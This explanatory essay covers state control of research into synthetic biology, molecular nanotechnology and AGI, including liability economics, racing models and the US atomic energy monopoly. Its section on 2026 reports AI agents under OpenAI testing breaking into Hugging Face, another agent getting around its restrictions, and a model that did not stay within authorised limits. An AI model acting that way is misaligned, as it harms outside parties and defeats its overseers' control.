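# State control of research into synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence

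## What state control of research means and what it would cover

State control of research means government authority over who may do a line of research, with what money and on what terms. All governments have some control. They choose which university projects to fund and inspect laboratories that keep dangerous germs. Some writers want far more control in three fields where they fear one accident or one hostile group could kill millions. These are synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms or their parts), molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules precisely) and artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). In the strongest proposals, the state owns or directs the research and bars private investors. Critics reply that no government could enforce such a rule, that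 the public would lose medicines and other benefits, and that officials who gain this much power may never give it up.

### Bill Joy and the case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, did much to get the three fields discussed as one problem. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and included intelligent machines under robotics. He had presented a short version in October 1999 in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*.

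Joy argued that all three technologies could self-replicate. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a machine that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. He also thought that knowledge alone might be enough to develop these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons at first required rare materials and closely guarded information. He noted that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, while almost all the work on the new technologies was being done by companies, for profit and under competitive pressure.

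Joy concluded that defensive shields would be as dangerous as what they guarded against. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

Joy's position gives little support to a state monopoly, though. He found it hard to imagine anyone pursuing these technologies only in national laboratories, because their commercial uses were too large and too hard to separate from the military ones. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets so that companies could accept inspection, and a code of conduct for scientists that would include whistleblowing. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. An early reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed the whole idea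 as unrealistic.

### A scale of control

Relinquishment is the most extreme option. Milder options let private researchers keep working but give the state some power over them.

1. Reporting duties. A company does the research it likes but has to disclose certain things about it. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, is an example: according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, it requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and incident reports.
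2. Conditions on public funding. A laboratory that takes the state's money accepts the state's rules, and a laboratory that does without the money escapes them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, attaches its safety rules for recombinant DNA to its grants in this way.
3. Licences. Nobody may do the work without permission, whoever pays. An American university that wants to run a research reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
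4. Government say over release. The research goes ahead, and officials have a voice in whether the results get out. Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, describes a weak form of this. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had engineered a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air, and a federal advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave the data out. The journals complied although the board had no formal power over them. The studies later came out with the board's support.
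5. Part-ownership. The state takes a share of a company and gets a shareholder's influence. China has an instrument that can serve this purpose in its government guidance funds, which seek both a financial return and progress on official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.
6. State monopoly. Only the state or its contractors may do the work or own the materials, as in American atomic energy after 1946.
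7. Relinquishment. Nobody does the work, and the ban binds the state as well. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned that choice into a treaty obligation.

The order is approximate, since part-ownership may well give a government less control than licensing does. A government with a tenth of a company's shares can lose every vote, while a licensing office can stop the work outright. Governments also combine the steps. Soft nationalisation, a recent term for controlling an AI company's decisions without taking it over, can use contracts, security rules and shareholdings at once.

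The largest step is the last, from state monopoly to relinquishment. Under a monopoly, the dangerous work continues in government-controlled facilities, so safety depends on how careful and trustworthy the government is. Relinquishment ends the work, but someone then has to check that it has stopped. Joy pointed out that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden research is harder to tell from legitimate research. This is a problem in biology, where a study of how a virus spreads can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers.

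### Who pays, who owns and who decides

People who want dangerous research to be "public" may mean that the state should pay for it, own the laboratories and what they produce, or decide what research may start or continue and what may leave the laboratory. The state often does one of these without the others.

The US government pays for much of the country's academic medical research but did not build most of the laboratories where that research is done. *Government-Funded Health and Biomedical Research Is Irreplaceable* (Dzau and Yamamoto, 2025) puts the NIH budget at about $47 billion in 2024 and describes how the government shares costs with universities and medical schools, whose researchers compete for grants. The universities own the buildings. Scientists propose projects and the agency chooses which to fund, so both help decide what is studied.

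A licensing law lets the state permit or forbid research that it neither funds nor owns. Buying AI gives the state weaker control. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) counts 1,743 US federal AI contracts in 2026, and the Department of Defense holds 98.9 percent of their potential value, or $90.7 billion. Potential value is a ceiling, not money spent, but a customer that large can still bargain over terms. Buying does not by itself give the customer ownership of the supplier's models or a veto over what the supplier trains next.

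The distinction matters because the arguments for state control address different problems. One worry is that investors push laboratories to hurry, and fixing that requires changing who funds or owns them. Another is that a dangerous result will leak. Ownership may not matter there, since a careless public laboratory can leak too, and safety depends on who can stop the work or contain the result.

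Business funds most American research. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal statistics centre for science, estimates total US spending on research and development in 2024 at $792 billion in constant 2017 dollars. Business funded $592 billion of that, about three-quarters, and the federal government $148 billion. The balance between business and federal funding differs considerably across the three disputed fields, as does their stage of development.

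The stage at which the state imposes control matters because of a problem that the British historian of science David Collingridge described. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well. Later they know enough, but by then companies and users have a stake in the technology and resist regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that societies have managed such risks better than this dilemma suggests. It lists risks from scientific research among those managed more effectively, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to control research. It also lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, and that description fits AI well.

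### Synthetic biology

Older genetic engineering moves existing stretches of DNA from one organism to another. In synthetic biology, as Wilson describes it, a biologist writes the DNA sequence from scratch, has a machine produce the molecules, and can then put them into an emptied cell. The American scientist Craig Venter used this method in 2010 to make a self-reproducing bacterium with a synthetic genome.

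The feared catastrophe is a designed pandemic. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival, argued that natural selection limits how destructive a germ can become. High lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period each occur in nature, and a designer might combine all three, so that a deadly infection would spread widely before anyone fell ill. The brief forecast that the knowledge and equipment might be modest compared with what a nuclear weapon requires, which would put the work within reach of a small group. How much hands-on laboratory skill the work would demand remains contested. A more remote fear is mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

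Synthetic biology is the only one of the three technologies that is already an everyday laboratory practice. Researchers order DNA from commercial suppliers, and in 2025 an American team reported using an AI model to write the genomes of working viruses that infect only bacteria. Nobody has publicly shown a human pathogen with the full combination of dangerous properties that the Oxford brief describes, but the bird flu work showed that scientists could deliberately give a virus one of them.

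Spending on synthetic biology is hard to separate from spending on the life sciences as a whole, where most of the money is private. Research!America (2022), an alliance that campaigns for medical research, put the federal share of US medical and health research spending at 25 percent in 2020, or $61.5 billion, including $48.9 billion from the NIH. *How does the NIH fit into the biomedical innovation ecosystem?* (2023), a leaflet from United for Medical Research, another group that supports NIH funding, gives industry's share as 66 percent. Research!America's *Updated 2025 NIH Fast Facts* (2025) puts industry's US research spending at more than $163 billion a year.

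Universities spent $67.3 billion on life sciences research in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. NCSES reports that the federal health department, which includes the NIH, supplied $30.9 billion of that, or about 46 percent. Rules attached to grants can therefore affect much of academic biology, but a company that funds its research from its own revenue can ignore them.

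### Molecular nanotechnology

Nanotechnology exists today as a large trade in nanomaterials, substances with structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across that gain useful properties from their small size. The machines that people fear when they hear the word do not exist. Wilson found nanomaterials in hundreds of products by 2012, including computer displays, cosmetics and paint. These materials may harm lungs or cells, which is an ordinary product safety question.

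Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal that the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s in his book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost any product, including more assemblers, by positioning molecules. In the "gray goo" scenario, self-copying machines escape and consume living things faster than anyone can stop them. The Future of Humanity Institute brief focuses more on weapons. It warns that if the technology is "achieved", cheap home fabricators could make weapons and defeat arms control, and the first country to have it could arm itself on a large scale and start an arms race.

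Forecasts in this field deserve caution. Joy wrote that physicists had once persuaded him that assemblers might not work at all, or not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when he heard that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". More than twenty-six years later, nobody has built one. Assemblers may still be possible, but a government that took control of the research today would be controlling designs and early chemistry.

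For the same reason, there are no useful figures on who funds assembler research. Public nanotechnology budgets go largely to materials, electronics and medicine, so quoting them would overstate the effort to build assemblers. The state would have no established assembler industry to displace.

### Artificial general intelligence

AGI would think and plan in every domain in which people can, unlike earlier AI systems, which worked in one domain, such as chess. The Future of Humanity Institute brief describes two dangers. While completing its task, a system more capable than its makers might take destructive actions that nobody foresaw. Or the system might work as intended and give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. The second danger complicates the case for state control, because a state could be the one to gain that advantage.

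In 2014 the brief described AGI as existing only in very primitive forms. It cited a 2012 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance of systems able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50 percent chance by 2050. As of late 2026, companies sell systems that write software and carry out long research tasks with limited supervision. People disagree about whether the best of these systems already meet some definition of AGI, and there is no agreed test to settle the question.

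Private companies developed 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. One came from academia, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, so outsiders, including governments, can inspect little unless a company gives them access.

Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, up 160 percent from the year before, according to Stanford HAI. The figure covers financing such as venture capital and private equity for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It understates private spending because it excludes acquisitions, public share offerings and what the largest technology companies spend from their own revenue on data centres. It is also too broad to measure investment in AGI alone, because it includes AI companies of every kind.

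Stanford HAI puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. One year of private investment was fourteen times that amount. China's reported private investment for 2025 was only $12.4 billion, but guidance funds there make public and private capital hard to separate, so comparing private investment alone probably understates Chinese spending.

Funding university computing research gives the American government little extra control over AI development. Federal agencies paid for about $2.6 billion of university research in computer and information sciences in the 2024 fiscal year, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. That was less than a tenth of what the health department alone spent on the life sciences. A rule attached to research grants would therefore bind many of the country's academic biologists but hardly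 affect the companies that train the most capable AI models.

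## Why private investment is said to make dangerous research riskier

Private investors fund most AI development and much of the life sciences. Anyone who wants the state to replace them needs a reason to think that private money makes a catastrophe more likely and that a government would do better. Economists and philosophers have developed several such reasons, partly with mathematics. They concern harm too large for a company to pay for, pressure to finish before a rival, and the number of people free to go ahead with the research.

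### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Suppose a company's research has a chance p of causing harm costing H, and the company has assets worth W. A court cannot take more than the company has, so the expected loss to the company's owners is p × min(H, W), while the expected loss to society is p × H. If H is smaller than W, these losses are equal, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company about the right incentive to be careful. If H is larger, the owners have no financial reason to consider the harm beyond W.

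Suppose a company worth $1 trillion does research that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion for society but only $1 billion for the owners, who can lose no more than the company is worth. A safeguard that costs $3 billion and halves the risk would save society $5 billion on average, so it is worth buying. It would save the owners only $500 million, so they would turn it down even if they were neither reckless nor wrong about the odds.

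Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that limited assets can lead a company to take up an activity that it should leave alone, and to spend too little on safety once it has started. His example of the first problem is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

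In Shavell's model, spending x on care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)H, but an uninsured owner who cares only about average returns minimises x + p(x)W. With the figures above, the owner stops spending when another dollar would lower the probability by one in 1 trillion, although further spending would benefit society until that reduction fell to one in 10 trillion.

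How much care a company takes depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so taking care only makes a payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so taking proper care frees it from liability. Shavell found that a negligence rule can therefore induce proper care even from a company whose assets would not cover the harm. But a court has to know what proper care is, which is hard to determine for a technology that nobody has used before.

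In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined how judgment-proof AI developers are by asking whether they could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might if their investors put in more money. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, had earlier treated limited assets as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other pressures mattered at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

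That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but the disasters used to argue for state control are hundreds of times larger, and no company could pay the full damages. The $1 trillion in the example is also generous, because it resembles a large company's stock-market value, which would collapse after such a disaster. If the owners had only $300 billion to lose, their expected loss would be $300 million.

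A legal duty to insure could in principle close the gap. Few companies would buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that they could otherwise leave to their victims. An insurer that had to pay for all of H would charge a premium of about p × H and would lower it for a company that bought the safeguard. Shavell showed that this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it cannot, the customer pays the same premium however careful it is and loses nothing in an accident, so it has less reason to take care than an uninsured company that could lose everything.

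The insurance industry is also too small to cover such a loss. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond their obligations, at about $1.1 trillion, a ninth of the harm in the example. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. Many insurers are preparing to stop covering the risk altogether. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies by mid-2026.

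Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving together. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports the view of Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but could not price a fault in a widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

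Several proposals would make companies pay more without taking the research away from them. Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums for disasters that no private insurer will cover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents of the kind that often accompany uninsurable ones, so that companies pay heavily for near misses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this may violate the constitutional right to due process, that such accidents may be hard to find, and that companies would get a confusing signal about what to change. Another paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a system borrowed from nuclear power, in which the developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a fixed cap that keeps the risk insurable.

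Shavell lists one remedy that would make shareholders or parent companies liable for harm that the company itself cannot pay for. These investors keep the profits of a risky project and leave the worst losses to others. He also considers safety regulation, which works however poor the company is, provided that the regulator knows what to require. But a company that obeys the rules still ignores whatever risk remains.

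A government has more at stake than a company because it can raise taxes and its voters may be among the victims, but it does not bear the whole loss either. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the losses in the example followed output, an American government that considered only American losses would count $2.5 billion of the $10 billion, which is more than the company would count but still far too little. The officials who approve an experiment stand to lose almost nothing themselves. State ownership would therefore narrow the gap between private and social loss, but the remaining gap would probably be large.

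### The pressure to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

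Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it wins one time in n and each win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. Below full safety, the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en). It rises with the number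 of teams and with enmity, and falls as μ grows, because a large μ means that the race depends mostly on skill and reducing safety does little to help a team win.

When every team knows every other team's skill, a leader that is ahead of the next team by Δ chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again up to full safety. It takes every precaution if its lead is large enough, and fewer as the lead shrinks. When teams know only their own skill, the weaker ones take the risks.

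The authors' formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, which surprised its authors. Contrary to the usual complaint about competition, extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

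These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Several AI companies now sell competing products, so the prize for being first may be smaller than the model assumes. Safety work can also make a product easier to sell. The model is useful for showing the direction of each effect and that a team may skimp on safety even though it would also suffer in a disaster.

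The model's results do not depend on whether the teams are private companies or government laboratories. A national project that absorbed five companies would end the race between them, but it might alarm foreign governments and start or intensify a race between states. When nobody knows any team's skill, the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) affect the result only through their product, so halving the number of teams while doubling the enmity would leave the danger unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, joint projects, building trust and sharing discoveries, none of which requires state ownership.

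The argument against private investment in particular has to rest on what companies compete for. Trout describes AI developers as fighting for market share in a contest they see as a matter of survival. He adds that safety research costs money early and that rivals can copy the results, so each company has a reason to let another pay for it. Companies do share one interest in safety, because an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, would damage every developer's reputation. Each would therefore like its rivals to be careful, though it may still prefer not to bear the cost itself. A state that funded safety research and published the results would solve that part of the problem without changing who owns the companies.

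### When any one of many can act

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a danger that arises even when nobody is racing to win and everyone wants only the common good. Suppose that several laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and that publication would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges for itself and may get it wrong. Because a single publication is enough to cause the harm, the laboratory most optimistic about publishing decides for everybody.

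If n actors judge independently and each wrongly decides to go ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 percent, the chance is 41 percent for five actors and 88 percent for twenty. In a fuller version of this model, each actor's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error. A project whose true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero has about an even chance of going ahead if four actors are free to start it.

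The clearest historical example in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits in the middle of the nineteenth century. One of them, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859 for hunting, and the rabbits' descendants stripped large areas of farmland. The paper also discusses the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. Bostrom later extended this concern in his vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future discovery could let small groups destroy civilisation unless states can stop them.

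Private investment adds to the number of actors, since each new company with a laboratory can act alone. But the figure of 41 percent assumes that the actors' mistakes are independent, whereas scientists in one field read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If all five laboratories made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be 10 percent, the same as for one. The true chance is presumably between these two figures. Shared mistakes also weaken the remedy, since a government would probably recruit its reviewers from the same field, and they would have the same blind spots.

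The curse also works in reverse, and Bostrom and his colleagues treat the two as the same problem. If any one member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose a project is good and each judge has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. If five independent laboratories are free to proceed, the project is lost only when all five reject it, which happens once in 100,000 cases. A single controller would reject it 10 percent of the time. If five separate offices must all approve, at least one would reject it 41 percent of the time.

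So a monopoly reduces one kind of error by accepting far more of the other. A majority vote among the five independent judges would do better than either arrangement, because the chance that at least three are wrong is under 1 percent whether the project is good or bad. Bostrom and his colleagues reach a similar result, finding that voting does almost as well as an all-knowing decision-maker could. They also note that a decision left to one person is still subject to that person's bias. Their argument is therefore a good reason to let a group decide together, but it gives little support to state ownership. The group could consist of scientists, as it did when American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety.

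National law is also limited because, if each country decides for itself, the country most optimistic about the project is the most likely to allow it. The same problem then arises among governments.

History is the weakest part of the case made by Bostrom and his colleagues. They acknowledge that many advances came from people whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most officials with access to them presumably disapproved. A reply essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this admission. In their own paper, Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so some rashness did them good. They think this deference may have gone, since modern science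 rewards whoever publishes first. That is plausible, but they don't measure it.

### What central control might lose

The case against state control centres on the possibility that a controller would block good work. Adam Thierer made that case in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, in reply to proposals for government stakes in AI companies. He argues that markets are a process of discovery: nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so many firms try different ones and most of them fail. Officials who own or direct the industry have to choose among the approaches before the results are in, and they would tend to protect the firms they had chosen. Several of today's leading AI developers were unknown to the public a few years ago, and Thierer doubts that such firms could emerge under a system of licences and reviews.

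Thierer's best historical evidence concerns regulators who came to serve the companies they regulated. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing firms. President Carter later put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board was beyond repair and helped to abolish it. Thierer also cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that politicians interfere in state-owned companies and use them for patronage. He warns that a government with a stake in AI companies could go further and influence the information their systems give the public.

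These examples show that state control can make an industry stagnate. But they come from industries such as airlines and broadcasting, where the dispute was over fares, market entry and consumer choice, and a failed experiment cost investors their money. Trial and error works well when people survive the errors, so it is a poor way to find out whether an engineered virus spreads. Thierer's argument is also weaker against public funding of research than against public direction of it. The internet, which he presents as a triumph of free experiment, began as a research network paid for by the Pentagon.

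How much lost innovation is worth accepting depends on the size of the risk. In the earlier example, a control that removed a 0.1 percent risk of $10 trillion in harm would be worth $10 billion. A general technology such as AI could easily create more value than that in a year, so a control that slowed it much would do more harm than good. At a 10 percent risk, the same control would be worth $1 trillion, and people who think human extinction is possible would value it even more highly. Much of the disagreement between Thierer and the advocates of state control is about the size of this risk, which nobody can reliably estimate. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every firm. These would preserve competition, but a tax on profits would not in itself make a laboratory safer.

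### What the AI companies did in 2026

A policy change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had presented itself as unusually cautious, is evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omitted this pledge, a change Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the rule s = Δ/e in the racing model, where the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

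The episode shows that competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it shows less about how safe the company's models were. Competition also did not settle every later decision. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, as the R Street Institute commentary mentions, and so gave up early sales of it.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

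The accident harmed an outside company that had not agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests, as one would expect from the argument about uncovered harm. But OpenAI could afford a loss of this size, so the case does not show what a company does when the possible harm exceeds its assets. It also does not show that investors caused the failure, because a public laboratory with equally weak containment could have had the same accident.

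OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their own work, which counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

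However, the companies acted after things had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when to stop and resume. The first pauses lasted weeks. A leading developer loses little from a short pause, so such a pause is not evidence of whether the same company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that problem on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Coordinating the pace, unlike admitting evaluators, requires rivals to join. People caught in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe would behave this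 way, willing to slow down if the others did but afraid to do it alone. Thierer's commentary suggests a less flattering explanation, which could be true of the same company, since he expects established AI firms to seek government protection that keeps newcomers out.

The motives behind the pauses are unclear, but they matter for policy. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Hindustan Times article describes potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. If fear of lawsuits and nervous investors produced the caution, then private incentives were partly working and stronger liability law would improve them. If the caution came instead from the personal convictions of a few executives, it could disappear when they leave or when money runs short.

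No government was publicly known to be running an AI project as capable as the companies' in 2026, so nobody can compare the companies' record with a state's. The closest evidence is what governments wanted from the companies. The Trump administration would have overseen an American state project. R Street Institute credits it with efforts to encourage wider AI development, before some of its officials began to discuss taking shares in the developers.

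## State monopolies in practice: atomic energy and biological weapons

Governments have run two dangerous fields of research, atomic energy and biological weapons, almost alone. The United States took atomic energy out of private hands in 1946. The Soviet Union, which had no private investors to exclude, built the largest known biological weapons programme.

### How the 1946 Act kept investors out

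At the end of the Second World War, the US Army controlled the laboratories and plants that had made the atomic bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred them to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), under five commissioners whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The AEC became the sole owner of all plants for producing fissionable material, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

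The AEC also owned the material, including any made later. A scientist who lawfully produced some in privately financed research would be compensated and might be allowed to keep it in the laboratory, but could not own it. The AEC could supply researchers with amounts too small for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety rules. An investor in nuclear power would therefore have depended on state-owned fuel.

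Congress allowed licences for civil uses after a report on each kind of use and a ninety-day wait while Congress was in session. But a licence could not cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. Since uranium reactors also make plutonium, this ruled out private nuclear power stations of the usual kind. Other licences were open to competitors as well, and the AEC could revoke them at any time.

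The patent rules removed another reason to invest. Congress barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, cancelled existing ones with compensation, and made inventors report such discoveries to the AEC. If a patent was essential to civil atomic energy, the AEC could open it to every licence holder in return for a royalty, so the inventor could not keep competitors from using the invention.

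The Act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered all data on atomic weapons, on the production of fissionable material and on its use for power, except what the AEC cleared for publication. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it, and even an idea that a private citizen works out alone can fall under the rule. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Staff of contractors and licence holders could see it only after the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". Electricity companies therefore struggled to learn enough about reactors to judge whether one would be profitable.

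In 1979, the government used this rule in court to try to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The AEC owned the sites, inspected the work and had to approve any subcontracts. The contractors earned fees and experience but did not own what they made. The government could therefore use industry's engineers without involving its investors, which is roughly what many advocates of state control want. The monopoly did not cover all of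 nuclear science. Congress told the AEC to support private research and to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research".

### Why Congress let companies in

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) calls the result "a virtual government monopoly". It lasted eight years, until the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the technical data. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another ten years.

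Walker, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that officials wanted to end the state monopoly on atomic energy because they feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first and win influence abroad. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had earlier been a reason for the monopoly. Thomas Murray, one of the atomic energy commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". A shortage of electricity had little to do with the decision, as forecasts in the early 1950s showed no urgent need for nuclear power. President Eisenhower and others also wanted to show that atomic science could do something better than make hydrogen bombs. Companies told Congress that they could make progress only if it relaxed the limits on information.

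Investors hesitated because nuclear power was expensive and an accident could ruin them. Under the 1954 Act, a company that used the government's nuclear material had to pay for any damage it caused. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but too little for a severe accident. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop building a power station near Chicago unless the government provided more protection.

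Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and left the government with much of the financial risk of plants it no longer owned. Walker describes the $500 million figure as rather arbitrary, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage from a reactor accident. The Act gave victims a source of compensation if the company responsible went bankrupt, but it also relieved owners of losses that might have made them more careful.

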